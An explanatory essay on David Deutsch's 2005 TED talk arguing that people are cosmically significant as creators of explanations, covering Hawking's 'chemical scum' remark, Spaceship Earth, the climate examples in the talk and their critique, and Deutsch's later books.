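# David Deutsch's talk "Chemical scum that dream of distant quasars" and the cosmic significance of people

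## Before 2005: Hawking's remark, Spaceship Earth and Deutsch's first reply

"Chemical scum that dream of distant quasars" is a talk that the physicist David Deutsch gave at the TED conference in July 2005. He argued against the common beliefs that human beings are insignificant in the universe and that Earth is a uniquely hospitable spaceship in a hostile void. He held that people matter on the cosmic scale because they can create explanations, and that their survival depends on creating the right knowledge in time. He had already published much of the case against insignificance in 1997. In later books and interviews he extended it to anything that can create explanations, including artificial minds.

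Deutsch works at Oxford, and his papers of the 1980s laid the foundations of quantum computation, the theory of computers that use quantum effects to do what ordinary machines cannot feasibly do. His philosophy comes mostly from Karl Popper, who held that knowledge grows when people guess at explanations and then criticise and test them, and that nobody derives a theory by generalising from observations. Deutsch told Walker in the podcast interview *Against Bayesianism* that buying one of Popper's books was "the beginning of a complete change of course".

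### The two beliefs

The phrase "chemical scum" is Stephen Hawking's. Notable Quotes, a quotations site, traces it to "Beyond Our Ken", an episode of the television series *Reality on the Rocks*, which aired on Channel 4 on 26 February 1995, according to TheTVDB's *Beyond Our Ken* (2024). The presenter, the comedian Ken Campbell, asked eminent scientists what The Independent's *Small screen* called "a barrage of stubbornly literal questions". Hawking said that the human race is "just a chemical scum on a moderate-sized planet", orbiting a very average star in the outer suburb of one galaxy among a hundred billion. He added that we are too insignificant for him to believe that "the whole universe exists for our benefit", which he compared to claiming that you would disappear if he closed his eyes.

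Hawking was rejecting the idea that the universe exists for our sake. Deutsch quotes only the first sentence of the remark and does not defend the idea that Hawking attacked in the rest. He disputes the inference that we make no difference because we are small. In another interview, reproduced on the website Knowol, Hawking called humans an advanced breed of monkeys on a small planet and then added, "we can understand the universe, and that makes us very special". That is close to what Deutsch would argue. Campbell met Deutsch too, and according to Hanks in *The consolation of Ken*, he finally found Deutsch's parallel universes impossible to suppose.

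The image of Spaceship Earth is older and began as one of plenty. In *Progress and Poverty* (1879), the economist Henry George described the world as a well-provisioned ship whose crew open a hatch and find more food when supplies on deck run short. By the 1960s the image had reversed. In 1965 Adlai Stevenson, the American ambassador to the United Nations, spoke there of passengers who depend on vulnerable reserves of air and soil.

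The economist Kenneth Boulding turned the image into a theory in *The Economics of the Coming Spaceship Earth* (1966), which contrasted two economies. In the "cowboy economy" of the open frontier, there is always somewhere else to go, so people can measure success by throughput, the volume of material that passes from mines and wells through production and consumption and out again as waste. In the "spaceman economy", Earth is a single ship "without unlimited reservoirs of anything", whether for extraction or for pollution. Throughput should then be kept low, and success depends on the condition of the total stock, which includes human bodies and minds. Any technique that maintains the stock with less production and consumption is a gain. Boulding thought matter could in principle circulate for ever, but energy could not, because of the second law of thermodynamics, so the ship would always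 need energy from the Sun.

The designer Buckminster Fuller used the metaphor with a different emphasis in *Operating Manual for Spaceship Earth* (1969). He marvelled at how well the ship protects its passengers, with the Sun at just the right distance and the Van Allen belts filtering radiation that would otherwise kill us. But "no instruction book came with it", and Fuller thought this was deliberate because it forced people to use their intellect. He compared the ship's stores, which had kept humanity alive through a long period of ignorance, to the food in an egg, which feeds a chick until it is strong enough to break the shell. He thought those stores were now running out, and that humanity had to rely on its intellect or perish.

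Neither man thought people helpless. Boulding ranked knowledge above matter and energy, and pointed out that Japan and Germany rebuilt most of their ruined capital within about ten years because the war had not destroyed what their people knew. Deutsch's disagreement with them is therefore narrower than the slogan suggests. They differ over whether the planet's reserves limit what people can do with knowledge, or whether what people know determines what counts as a reserve. The same person can also hold both the "chemical scum" and Spaceship Earth views. The Irish Examiner's *Humanity is just scum, says Hawking* reports a press conference in Bombay at which Hawking used the "chemical scum" phrase again while urging people to look after the planet, and warned of runaway warming and accidental nuclear war.

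### Explanation and universality

Deutsch first answered Hawking in *The Fabric of Reality* (1997). His answer depends on two ideas he sets up earlier in the book.

One is explanatory knowledge, which is knowledge of what is there and why it behaves as it does. A formula that gives the position of every planet on every date summarises infinitely many facts, but someone can memorise it without understanding why planets move. General relativity explains their motion by attributing gravity to the curvature of space and time, and the predicted positions follow from that. Deutsch is arguing against instrumentalists, who hold that a theory is only a tool for predicting the results of experiments. He imagines that an extraterrestrial scientist gives us an oracle that predicts the outcome of any possible experiment but offers no reasons. Engineers could describe a spaceship to it and learn that the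 ship would explode on take-off, but they could not learn from it how to prevent the explosion or how to design the ship in the first place. For both they would have to understand how the ship was supposed to work. The oracle would save them the expense of laboratories and test flights, but they would still have to do all the theorising.

The other idea is universality, the capacity of one physical system to model or explain anything that can be explained. It starts from Alan Turing's proof that a single machine of a certain simple type, the universal Turing machine, can carry out every computation that any other machine of that type can, given the right program. Physical objects carry out all computation, and as Quanta Magazine's *Quantized Columns* (2015) explains, the same laws of physics govern things as different as a person with an abacus and a chip running a flight simulator. Deutsch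 (1985), in *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer*, therefore turned Turing's mathematical result into a physical principle: one universal computer, working by finite means, can perfectly simulate any finitely realizable physical system. Turing's machine cannot do this in classical physics, because it moves in discrete steps while classical quantities vary continuously. Deutsch proposed a quantum version of the machine to solve this problem.

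The book restates the principle in terms of virtual reality. We can build a single object that can mimic, as accurately as we like, every environment that physics allows, provided that someone keeps adding memory and gives it enough time. Brains are also physical objects that run models of their surroundings. Turing had in mind a mathematician doing calculations, and a person with enough paper and patience can work through any computer program by hand, step by step. On this view, brains and computers differ in speed and memory, but both can model every kind of physical process.

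A computer that simulates everything perfectly would be an oracle, and Deutsch has just argued that an oracle explains nothing, so his argument needs more than perfect simulation, as he recognizes. He writes that science requires that a physical object be able to hold the laws themselves as well as their predictions, and he maintains that the actual laws of physics meet this requirement. His evidence is that, from Galileo through Newton and Einstein to quantum mechanics, people who had one theory were able to find the next in a reasonable time. He qualifies this with "thus far at least", which matters because a run of successes is a good reason to expect more of them but does not prove that a human mind can understand everything in nature.

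### The Sun, the Great Wall and the bear

In Chapter 8 of the book, "The Significance of Life", Deutsch begins by making the strongest case he can that life is insignificant. A large solar flare could sterilise the Earth at once while affecting the Sun no more than a raindrop affects an erupting volcano. Astronomers like to say that the solar system consists of the Sun, Jupiter and some impurities. Deutsch then quotes Hawking, before denying that life is insignificant.

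Deutsch's main argument is about the future of the Sun. Stellar theory predicts that it will shine steadily for about another five billion years, then swell to about a hundred times its present diameter as a red giant and engulf the Earth. If anyone is still living here, they may prefer to stop it. Physicists already know in outline how that could work: people would take matter out of the Sun, because lighter stars burn their fuel more slowly. If our descendants succeed, the standard theory's prediction for the Sun will have been wrong because it left out life. Deutsch concludes that the colour of the Sun ten billion years from now depends on "politics and economics and the outcomes of wars", on what problems people solve, and on how they treat their children, but not on the geology of Venus or the craters of the Moon.

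The physics of this argument looks sound. Lifting a kilogram from the Sun's surface clear of its gravity takes about 2 × 10¹¹ joules, and the Sun radiates about 4 × 10²⁶ joules every second. One per cent of that output, used without loss, would remove a tenth of the Sun's mass in roughly 300 million years. Nobody knows how to build the equipment, but there is enough energy and enough time. The argument shows that people could affect a star, but gives no reason to think that they will. Deutsch says so himself, and his point requires only that the outcome depends on what our descendants know and how they choose to use it. They might emigrate instead, or refrigerate the Earth. He also believes that they will eventually control the Sun, but he defends that elsewhere in the book, and the chapter's argument does not depend on it.

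A pessimist may answer that humanity will destroy itself long before it can affect the Sun, or will survive only by holding technology back, so astronomers can safely leave people out of their predictions. Deutsch replies that no law of physics implies that we are doomed. The pessimist has to rely on something like "scientific knowledge has outrun moral knowledge", which is a theory about human affairs, and so is also using such a theory to predict the Sun.

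That argument works against anyone who thinks astrophysics can ignore people as a matter of principle, but it is weaker than it looks as a proof that people are important. Anyone forecasting the result of a chess tournament assumes that nobody will burn down the hall, but that doesn't make arsonists important to chess. If the chance of humanity ever reaching the Sun is one in a million, an astronomer needs only that number from the study of human affairs. Deutsch's better point is that very few things on Earth, or on any planet, could change a star at all. He also asks whether the pessimism is supposed to cover every intelligent species in every galaxy. If just one of them lasts for billions of years, life has a part in the physical development of the universe. This makes the conclusion safer but changes its subject, since the species that matters may not be ours. In principle astronomers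 could look for the difference, because civilisations that altered many stars would change the expected proportions of stars of different colours in the Galaxy. Deutsch concedes that observations so far are consistent with there being nobody else out there.

Deutsch uses the Great Wall of China to answer a simpler objection, that people weigh too little to matter much. By his figures, the whole human race weighed about ten million tonnes in the third century BC, and it built a wall weighing about three hundred million. Plants, which have no intelligence, made the thousand trillion tonnes of oxygen in the atmosphere. Mass is therefore a poor measure of influence. Deutsch proposes knowledge instead, which he defines broadly enough to include the information in genes that keeps them in existence. The example does little more than answer the objection, because the wall's mass is still only about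 one part in twenty trillion of the Earth's. The claim that people could affect stars depends entirely on the argument about the Sun.

The chapter's last argument is the strangest and, unlike the others, depends on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum theory, on which our universe is one of a vast number that exist in parallel. Deutsch takes a ten-letter segment of a bear's gene and supposes that the same ten letters also occur by chance in a stretch of DNA that does nothing. Within our universe the two segments are physically identical, but random mutations differ between universes. In the gene, nearly every change would have stopped the sequence from being copied, so the gene has the same letters in almost all nearby universes where the bear exists. In the nonfunctional stretch, changes did no harm and accumulated, so the letters vary from one universe to the next. Across universes,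 matter that carries knowledge has a regular structure, like a crystal, and nothing else of any complexity does. Galaxies, for example, vary because tiny differences in the original gas produced quite different patterns of stars.

If this is right, knowledge is a basic physical property, and living things and thinkers are the largest distinctive structures in existence. Deutsch's one-line summary of the chapter, in *Excerpt of The Fabric of Reality*, is "Life and thought create the largest-scale structure in the multiverse." Fewer physicists would accept this than any other part of his argument. In Peach's *David Deutsch*, an interview in the December 2000/January 2001 issue of *Philosophy Now*, Deutsch estimated that at most ten per cent of physicists talk in terms of many universes. If there is only one universe, the Sun and the Great Wall are still the same structures, but the gene's structure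 across universes does not exist. A reader who believes in one universe can say only that the gene *would* have been the same had history gone a little differently.

All of this concerns people's causal and explanatory importance: what they can do to the universe, and whether anyone can understand it without taking them into account. Chapter 8 does not argue the separate question of whether human lives have value on a cosmic scale. When Peach asked how physics might help to explain our existence, Deutsch said that scientists had agreed for four hundred years that humans are insignificant in the fundamental scheme of things, and that this consensus would probably break down. People might colonise the Galaxy and would then be bound to alter it, he said, and the creation of knowledge now had to count among the fundamental processes of nature. He said the arguments for insignificance "have all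 fallen away". But he did not claim to know "what the true role of humans is", and he said that nobody yet understood in detail how human affairs fit in with the forces and energies that physics already describes.

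## July 2005: the argument of the talk, step by step

Deutsch gave the talk at the TEDGlobal conference in Oxford. TED's page for Deutsch's *Chemical scum that dream of distant quasars* (2005) shows about 2.7 million views and describes the talk as being about the survival of our species, which is the subject of the second half. The first half uses new examples to argue again that people are not insignificant, and the claims about survival depend on that argument. Deutsch's *What is our place in the cosmos?* (2005) is a slightly expanded text of the talk that differs in places from the transcript.

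### A typical place

Deutsch starts with two things that "everyone already knows", both of which he thinks are false. One is Spaceship Earth, the belief that our environment is uniquely suited to our evolution, our present existence and our future survival. The other is Hawking's remark that we are scum on a typical planet of a typical star. Deutsch says only that the two seem to conflict a little, since the first makes our environment very unusual and the second makes it ordinary. He is right to be careful, because Earth could be an ordinary planet by astronomers' standards and still be the only place where we can live.

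Deutsch first considered whether our place in the universe is typical. From a few hundred miles away, Earth would look like a blue planet. From 100,000 light years, the whole Galaxy would be in view. A typical place is a thousand times farther away, because most of space is nowhere near any galaxy. Deutsch announced that TED had arranged a virtual-reality rendering of the view from there, and asked for the lights to be turned off. Intergalactic space is pitch dark, less than three degrees above absolute zero, and a million times emptier than the best vacuum then possible on Earth. He said that if the nearest star exploded as a supernova while you were looking straight at it, you would not see a glimmer.

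A short calculation supports that last claim for the great empty regions Deutsch has in mind, though not for places just outside a galaxy. Astronomers measure brightness in magnitudes, with lower numbers for brighter objects. An object's absolute magnitude is how bright it would look from 10 parsecs, or about 33 light years. A bright supernova has an absolute magnitude of about −19.3, and the faintest stars people can see without a telescope appear at about +6. An object looks five magnitudes fainter from ten times as far away, so the supernova fades from view at 10 × 10^(25.3/5) parsecs, a little under 4 million light years. At 100 million light years, it would be about 700 times too faint to see.

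The demonstration establishes that matter, light and warmth are extremely rare by volume, but it does not quite refute Hawking. He was comparing Earth with other planets and the Sun with other stars, while Deutsch compares Earth with points picked at random from the whole of space. Nearly all such points are dark and empty, unlike most planets. Deutsch partly concedes this in the expanded text, where he calls Hawking's remark "entirely true, just misleading".

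### The quasar and the hub

People have never been to intergalactic space, so Deutsch asks how they know what it is like. His example is the quasar, an object that looks like a star through a telescope but isn't one. Billions of years ago, material at the centre of a distant galaxy collapsed towards a supermassive black hole. Magnetic fields drove some of the matter and energy back out in narrow jets, which lit up lobes of gas with the brilliance of perhaps a trillion suns. Being in such a jet would be like standing next to a supernova for millions of years.

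A human brain is about as unlike that jet as a physical object can be, yet it can hold a working model of the jet. Deutsch says the model has the same mathematical relationships and causal structure as the jet, whereas a photograph shows only how a quasar looks. Someone who understands the model can therefore work out what would happen if the black hole were heavier or the magnetic field weaker. Deutsch calls this resemblance knowledge. It improves over time as people correct their explanations, and he calls that improvement the growth of knowledge.

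Deutsch concludes that we are "a chemical scum that is different", because we have universality. Our structure contains the structure of everything else with ever-increasing precision, which makes Earth a "hub". He considers the fact that the laws of physics allow such a hub, or "even mandate" one, among the most important facts about the physical world. This importance is explanatory, because a description of the universe that left us out would omit the fact that one part of the universe is modelling the rest.

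The quasar example supports some of these claims better than others. It is good evidence that one physical system can model another that is utterly unlike it, even if no single astronomer has the whole model in her head and much of it is in papers and computer simulations. Extending the claim from quasars to "everything" requires the universality argument of 1997, so it also relies on a run of past successes. When Deutsch says that this place "and not other places in the universe" is a hub, he assumes that there is no intelligent life elsewhere, which no one knows. If there is, Earth is less special, but knowledge is just as important. Our existence shows that the laws of physics permit explainers, but Deutsch gives no argument that they require them.

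### The cube

Deutsch agrees with Hawking on one point, that none of this takes any special physics. It takes matter, energy and evidence. Creating knowledge is a kind of computation, and nobody knows how to build a computer without matter. Making the computer and the media that store what people discover takes energy. Evidence lets people choose between rival explanations, and Earth has always had plenty. People first tested Newton's law of gravity about three hundred years ago, with evidence that had been falling on every square metre of the planet for billions of years.

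Deutsch then argues that scientists could work even in intergalactic space, which has less matter, energy and evidence than anywhere else. He asks the audience to imagine a cube of it as big as the solar system. The cube would contain "over a million tons of matter", enough for a space station and a colony of scientists. They would collect the hydrogen and fuse it into the heavier elements they needed, and the fusion would also supply their power. With a telescope of present-day design they would see the same galaxies that we do, and with a better one they could study stars and planets. Biology would be the hardest science, since a field trip to the nearest life would take several hundred million years.

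Deutsch's figure of a million tons is cautious. The mean density of ordinary matter in the universe is about 4 × 10⁻²⁸ kilograms per cubic metre, or roughly one hydrogen atom per four cubic metres. Neptune's orbit is about 9 × 10¹² metres across. A cube of that width has a volume of about 7 × 10³⁸ cubic metres and holds about 300 million tonnes at the mean density, so it would hold more than a million tonnes even in a void with a hundredth of that density. This matter could also supply ample energy. Fusing a million tonnes of hydrogen into helium would release about 6 × 10²³ joules, roughly what the world now uses in a thousand years.

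Collecting the gas is much harder. A sheet the size of Italy, dragged from one side of the cube to the other, would sweep up about one gram. Intergalactic gas is mostly ionised, so magnetic fields might collect it instead, but the colonists would still have to bring the machinery to generate them. Deutsch admits that all this is far beyond present technology, but argues that if the laws of physics do not forbid something, then in a comprehensible universe only not knowing how can prevent us from doing it. Any such cube could become a hub, as could almost any other environment, including a polluted Earth, and "the limiting factor, there and here, is not resources" but knowledge.

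The argument leaves out where the colonists come from. They have to bring equipment and what Deutsch calls "the right knowledge to start it off" into the cube, and they can only have got these in a place that already supported them. People would never have evolved in the cube, whereas on Earth life began and people appeared without anyone knowing how to do anything. Spaceship Earth, as Deutsch stated it, was a claim about our evolution, our present existence and our future survival, and the cube bears only on our future survival. Even there, it shows only that a ruined Earth would be habitable for people who knew enough, not that the people living on it would know enough. Buckminster Fuller could accept the whole argument and still insist that Earth's stored resources, which he compared to the food in an egg, have to last until people have learned to live without them.

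### Survival without odds

Deutsch says that this view of ourselves should make us feel vulnerable as well as special, because it implies that our survival depends on having the right knowledge. A supernova a few light years away would kill everybody. He cites the astronomer Martin Rees, who had recently published a book on dangers ranging from astrophysical events to failed experiments and terrorism. By Deutsch's account, Rees gave civilisation a 50 per cent chance of surviving the century.

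Deutsch agrees that the danger is real but rejects the estimate of 50 per cent. He doesn't think probability is "the right category", because the outcome depends on whether we create the relevant knowledge in time, and that is not a matter of chance. He doesn't expand on this in the talk. One argument for it is Popper's point that nobody can predict future discoveries in detail, because anyone who could would already have made them. "50 per cent" has a clear meaning for a coin toss because the mechanism is fixed, whereas the prospects of civilisation depend on ideas that nobody has had yet.

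Rees could answer that his figure expresses how confident he is, not a frequency. A government that can pay for only some protections also has to rank the dangers somehow, and Deutsch does not suggest another way to do it. Deutsch himself uses a rough frequency when he says that the overwhelming majority of all species and civilisations that ever existed are gone. He infers that our only hope is the one feature that sets us apart, the ability to create new explanations. That is reasonable for species but less convincing for civilisations. The Romans and the Maya had the same ability and still lost their civilisations, so people also have to use it fast enough.

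### Global warming and the two tablets

Deutsch then applies the argument to global warming, "not because I want to advocate any particular solution" but as an illustration. He says that he is a layman on the subject and that a layman should take the prevailing scientific theory seriously. According to that theory, it was already too late to avoid a disaster. The best option was to restrict emissions under something like the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that set targets for industrialised countries. That would cost hundreds of billions of dollars, which he calls a disaster in itself, and even its supporters claimed only that it would postpone the problem a little. He says it had probably been too late since before anyone noticed the danger, and was probably already too late in the 1970s, when the best available theory was that industrial emissions were about to bring on an ice age that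 would kill billions.

He concludes that "we can't always know". No precaution, and no precautionary principle, can avoid a problem nobody has foreseen, so people need to be good at fixing problems as well as avoiding them. His example is medicine, which doesn't consist of teaching people how to avoid punches on the nose. If medical researchers gave up on cures and worked only on prevention, he says, they would achieve very little of either.

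Deutsch concedes that when people know a disaster is coming and can avert it for less than the disaster would cost, "there's not going to be much argument". He accepts prevention but objects to relying on it alone. He complains that the world in 2005 was full of plans to cut emissions at any cost, when it should also have been full of plans to lower the temperature or to live with a higher one, cheaply and efficiently. He mentions two ideas that were fringe research at the time, swarms of mirrors in space to deflect sunlight and encouraging aquatic organisms to absorb more carbon dioxide.

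The talk ends with two stone tablets, one reading "Problems are inevitable" and the other "Problems are soluble", though on stage Deutsch gave them in the opposite order. In the expanded text, he calls them a better way of phrasing his two denials but doesn't say which tablet corresponds to which belief. The natural pairing is that problems are inevitable because no spaceship keeps us safe, and soluble because people can come to understand anything. "Soluble" means that anyone with the right knowledge could solve the problem, but people may not find the solution in time.

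His point about precaution is true almost by definition, since nobody can take a specific precaution against something they have not imagined, but people can prepare in general ways. In *The Genesis Strategy* (1976), the climatologist Stephen Schneider argued for policies that would work under any change of climate, without predicting either warming or cooling. Reserves of food or money are preparations of this kind. Deutsch could fairly say that they support his argument, as part of the ability to put things right. But they are also precautions, and people must commit resources to them long before anyone knows what they are for.

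### What climate scientists expected in the 1970s

Deutsch's account of 1970s climate science is wrong. *The Myth of the 1970s Global Cooling Scientific Consensus* (Peterson, Connolley and Fleck, 2008) reviewed the scientific literature from 1965 to 1979 for papers relevant to the climate of the coming decades or century. It found 7 papers that pointed to cooling, 20 that were neutral and 44 that pointed to warming. The cooling papers received only 12 per cent of the citations. The 24 eminent climatologists in a 1977 survey collectively tended to expect slight warming.

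His version does have sources. In 1971 Ichtiaque Rasool and Stephen Schneider calculated that a fourfold increase in aerosols, the fine particles in polluted air, might be enough to trigger an ice age. Critics soon found flaws in the calculation, and later work showed that it overestimated the cooling and underestimated the warming from carbon dioxide. The billions of deaths in his version resemble a forecast in *The Cooling* (1976), a popular book by Lowell Ponte. The climatologist who wrote its preface said there were very few pages he could accept without questioning their accuracy, precision or balance.

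The history also counts against the claim that it was too late before anyone realised the danger. Advisers to President Johnson warned in 1965 that carbon dioxide from fossil fuels could change the climate markedly by 2000. In 1979 a panel of the US National Research Council estimated that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet by 1.5 to 4.5 °C, and the foreword to its report cautioned against waiting to see. People did little in response to these warnings.

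Deutsch could have found a better example further back. In 1896, as Peterson and colleagues recount, the Swedish scientist Svante Arrhenius calculated that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the Earth by 5 to 6 °C, but he thought the doubling would take 3,000 years of burning fossil fuels. The people who had built the coal economy before him had no warning. The cooling scare is also awkward for anyone who prefers fixing problems to avoiding them. In 1975 *Newsweek* discussed melting the Arctic ice cap by spreading black soot on it. Doing so would have added to the warming that most researchers already expected.

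### Cheaper prevention, disputed repair

Deutsch's other premise was that cutting emissions is ruinously expensive and only delays the problem. "Disaster" was a strong word for the expense even in 2005, when the world economy produced roughly $47 trillion and a bill of $500 billion would have been about one per cent of that. He was right that Kyoto could only postpone the problem, since its targets were modest. But according to SRM360, a website about sunlight reflection, eliminating carbon dioxide emissions altogether would stop the warming, though it would not reverse it.

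The costs have since fallen a long way. Ecoportal's *El costo de la generación eléctrica renovable se posiciona por debajo* (2026) cites International Renewable Energy Agency figures that more than 90 per cent of new renewable energy projects are cheaper than the alternatives. Creamer (2026), in *Co-location of utility-scale solar with batteries emerging as ‘default configuration’*, reports the agency's estimate that large batteries cost about 95 per cent less in 2025 than in 2010. Holder (2026), in *IRENA*, reports the agency's finding that renewable electricity saved the world $480 billion in fossil fuel costs in 2025. That one-year saving, before subtracting the cost of building the plants, is on the scale of the cost that Deutsch called a disaster.

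This undermines his example but supports his theory. People learned to make something expensive cheap, which is what he says knowledge lets people do. But much of that learning came from trying to prevent warming, because governments that subsidised solar panels to cut emissions also helped manufacturers bring the price down. By the rule in his concession, the case for cutting emissions is far stronger now than in 2005.

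Emissions are still not falling fast enough. Symes (2026) writes in *Exploring Climate Cooling* that current policies put the world on track for at least 2.8 °C of warming. This supports the other half of Deutsch's case, that people should also learn to lower the temperature. Symes directs a research programme on this at ARIA, a British state agency that funds high-risk science. The programme has £56.8 million and 22 projects, some of which involve small outdoor experiments. ARIA reports that only one team has so far used its funding to run an outdoor experiment, in which it pumped seawater onto Arctic ice to thicken it. In October 2026 more than 250 people met in Reykjavik for three days to discuss deliberate intervention in the climate, according to Heatmap News' *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026). The subject is no longer fringe, but it remains very controversial.

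Most of the attention goes to spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere, not to Deutsch's mirrors. Lazard (2026) reports in *Planetary Power* that this could start to cool the planet within months, but that climate models disagree about its effect on rainfall in some regions. Gruener (2026) writes in *A Plan to Answer the Sunlight Reflection Question* that, six decades after the first papers, nobody can say whether the world could ever use the method responsibly. Her organisation has listed 45 research activities to find out. In May 2026 the United Nations Environment Programme concluded that the evidence does not support sunlight reflection as a viable solution, though SRM360 notes that it also asked for further assessment. Florida, Louisiana and Tennessee have banned such interventions. The Federation of American Scientists' *Conspiracy Theories Should Not Dictate Research* attributes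 the bans partly to people confusing the interventions with the "chemtrails" of conspiracy theory.

The most direct challenge to Deutsch comes from a group of legal, social and natural scientists led by the lawyer Margaretha Wewerinke-Singh. According to the University of Amsterdam's *Precaution means non-use* (2026), they argue that precaution in international law rules out developing solar geoengineering, including outdoor experiments. They say that no small test could show how it would affect the whole climate, and that a test large enough to do so would impose the risks it was meant to measure. If people stopped abruptly after years of cooling, temperatures would rebound sharply. In April 2026, Symes had argued against people who thought it safest to avoid research entirely. He wrote that the risks of research have to be weighed against those of 2.8 °C of warming, and that without evidence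 somebody may one day use the technology without proper scrutiny.

Wewerinke-Singh and her colleagues also deny that the main difficulties are gaps in knowledge, because more research will not settle who has the right to decide the planet's temperature. Deutsch would probably say that people can learn to solve that problem too, since he counts political and moral ideas as knowledge. In that broad sense, knowledge may well be the limiting factor. But then the knowledge we lack most is how to get nearly two hundred governments to agree, and we would not learn that by designing a better mirror.

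## From 2011: the argument restated about people, and its critics

In the 2005 talk, Deutsch argued for the importance of a place, Earth. He described it as a hub, which would be unique only if nobody else in the universe was doing science. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he makes the argument about people instead, "whom I shall henceforward define as entities that can create explanatory knowledge" (quoted in Goodreads' *The Beginning of Infinity Quotes*).

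The definition does not depend on biology. An extraterrestrial astronomer is a person, and so is a human being who has altered her own genes. An artificial general intelligence (AGI), a program that created explanations as we do, would be one too. In the 2013 Nautilus interview *Are We Important to the Universe?*, Deutsch said that beings elsewhere who can create explanations "are like us in the most important way".

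The definition serves one purpose but works poorly for others. Someone in an irreversible coma cannot create explanations, but few of us would say she is no longer a person in the sense that matters to doctors and courts.

On this account, people are important because of what explanations let them do. Genes can hold knowledge only of things that affected whether they spread, so no gene will ever contain knowledge about quasars. Explanatory knowledge has no such restriction. Deutsch told Nautilus that almost all possible physical transformations can happen only where there is a great deal of knowledge. He gave no way of counting transformations, so "almost all" is loose, but the idea is that atoms could form vastly more things, including telescopes, than they ever form unaided.

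The view he opposes is now called the Principle of Mediocrity, which holds that nothing about humans is significant in the cosmic scheme of things. Deutsch grants that it grew out of a good habit, since scientists have often made progress by dropping theories that put humans at the centre. The qualifier "in the cosmic scheme of things" is needed because humans obviously matter by their own moral values. A defender of the Principle answers that those values explain only how the "chemical scum" behaves.

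Deutsch first replies that we are not typical even as matter. *David Deutsch On Why It's False to Say Our Lives Don't Matter* (Maden, 2022) quotes him as saying that about 80 per cent of matter is thought to be dark matter, which neither emits nor absorbs light. (Recent measurements put it nearer 84 per cent.) He adds that the most common form of the rest is hot plasma, whereas we contain liquids and complex chemicals that exist only at much lower temperatures. This answers the claim that we are made of ordinary stuff, but it doesn't show that we are important, because everyday objects such as cheese are just as unusual.

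### Oxfordshire in its primeval state

The book also has a new argument against Spaceship Earth. In a passage that appears in the reading notes *The Beginning of Infinity by David Deutsch*, he writes that intergalactic space would kill him in seconds, and that Oxfordshire in its primeval state might do it in hours. People built Oxfordshire's present life-support system out of clothing, fire, houses and farms. Even in the part of Africa where our species evolved, people relied on skills they had to learn from one another. On this view, the biosphere supplies raw materials, and people use knowledge to turn them into life support.

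So other places could support us too. The Marginalian (2011) quotes Peter Forbes, who reviewed the book for The Independent and had always thought space colonisation "an idle fantasy". Deutsch convinced him that people could colonise the Moon, and that after a while living there would seem natural.

The argument is right about clothes and farming, but it understates the difference between Oxfordshire and the Moon. A person with a coat, a fire and some food can survive a night in Oxfordshire because the air is already there. In 1991 eight people sealed themselves inside Biosphere 2, a glass enclosure in Arizona with its own soil, plants and small sea. Over sixteen months the oxygen fell from about 21 per cent of the air to about 14, and the managers had to pump more in. Researchers later found that microbes in the rich soil were using up the oxygen, while the concrete absorbed carbon dioxide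 that the plants would otherwise have converted back into oxygen. Deutsch could fairly say that ignorance caused the problem and an explanation solved it. But the crew needed oxygen from outside before anyone had the explanation, and Earth has no outside supply.

### Whatever the laws of physics permit

Deutsch's claim that problems are soluble rests on a more general one. Take any physical transformation, to be performed in a given time with given resources. Either the laws of nature forbid it, or people could achieve it with the right knowledge. He argues for this by contradiction:

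1. Suppose that no law of nature forbids a certain transformation, but that people could never bring it about, whatever they knew.
2. Their inability would then be a regularity in nature, and a testable one, since a single success would refute it.
3. Every regularity in nature has an explanation.
4. The explanation of this one would be a law of nature, or a consequence of such laws.
5. The laws of nature would therefore forbid the transformation after all, which contradicts the first step.

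The third step is the most open to question, because it assumes that the world is fully comprehensible. Anyone who thinks that some facts have no explanation can reject it, though Deutsch regards that view as equivalent to believing in the supernatural.

Even if the argument is sound, it shows only that the right knowledge would solve a problem, not that people can create that knowledge. Suppose a safe opens only to a password of a hundred random characters. Anyone who knew the password could open it in a minute, so opening it is achievable given the right knowledge. But nobody can find the password by inventing and criticising explanations, and trying every possibility would take far longer than the universe has existed. A burglar would drill the safe instead, and Deutsch expects people to find ways round obstacles like this, but that expectation doesn't follow from the argument.

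In Chapter 9, Deutsch draws from this argument what he calls the principle of optimism: "All evils are caused by insufficient knowledge." If no law of nature prevents people from removing an evil, they lack only the knowledge of how to do it. An obvious objection is that a tyrant may know what he is doing. Deutsch would answer that moral and political knowledge count too. He holds that right and wrong are real because our best explanations of what to do next refer to them. He also holds that good institutions let people remove a bad ruler without violence.

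"Caused" is still too strong, because a bacterium killed the victims of the Black Death, and ignorance explains only why nobody stopped it. Deutsch comes close to saying this when he calls optimism "a way of explaining failure, not prophesying success".

### The great monotony and an asteroid

Deutsch returned to the cosmic scale in a second TED talk, *After billions of years of monotony, the universe is waking up*, released in October 2019. According to Amara's transcript, he said that the young universe quickly produced the first atoms, stars, black holes and galaxies. Then, perhaps 12 or 13 billion years ago, new kinds of astronomical object stopped appearing. He calls the time since then the great monotony.

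He explains it by a "hierarchy rule", under which big, massive, powerful things strongly affect lesser things, and not the other way round. When a comet hits the Sun, the Sun vaporises it and carries on as before. Since details hardly affect large objects, their behaviour stays simple, and nothing very new can happen to them. But the hierarchy rule is not a law of nature, and on Earth it has failed. The first genes for photosynthesis, though only the size of molecules, transformed the planet's surface. Deutsch says they reversed the rule by a factor of 10⁴⁰. When human knowledge achieves the same factor, he says, it will "pretty much control the entire galaxy".

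He doesn't say how he arrived at the number, but a rough calculation gives a result close to it. A gene a thousand letters long weighs about 10⁻²¹ kilograms and the oxygen in the atmosphere about 10¹⁸, a ratio of 10³⁹. The stars of the Galaxy outweigh one person by about the same factor. The comparison overstates the effect of a single gene molecule, because it took countless copies more than a billion years to fill the air with oxygen.

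Small things also had large effects long before there was life. Deutsch himself pointed out in 1997 that tiny differences in the original gas produced quite different galaxies. But those differences only produced more galaxies. Knowledge is unusual because it can lead to new kinds of things, and people can choose which ones.

His example is that Earth will soon be the only known object in the universe that "turns aside incoming asteroids instead of attracting them". He had also used asteroids in the book, where he put the chance of a major impact at one in 250,000 in any year and said that a typical person was far more likely to die in an impact than in an aeroplane crash. Air accidents were then killing somewhat under a thousand of the world's seven billion people a year, so an impact would have to kill more than about one person in thirty for its risk to be larger. But the one-in-250,000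 figure is a long-run average, and by 2011 astronomers had greatly reduced the known risk by finding about nine-tenths of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre wide, none of which was on course to hit Earth.

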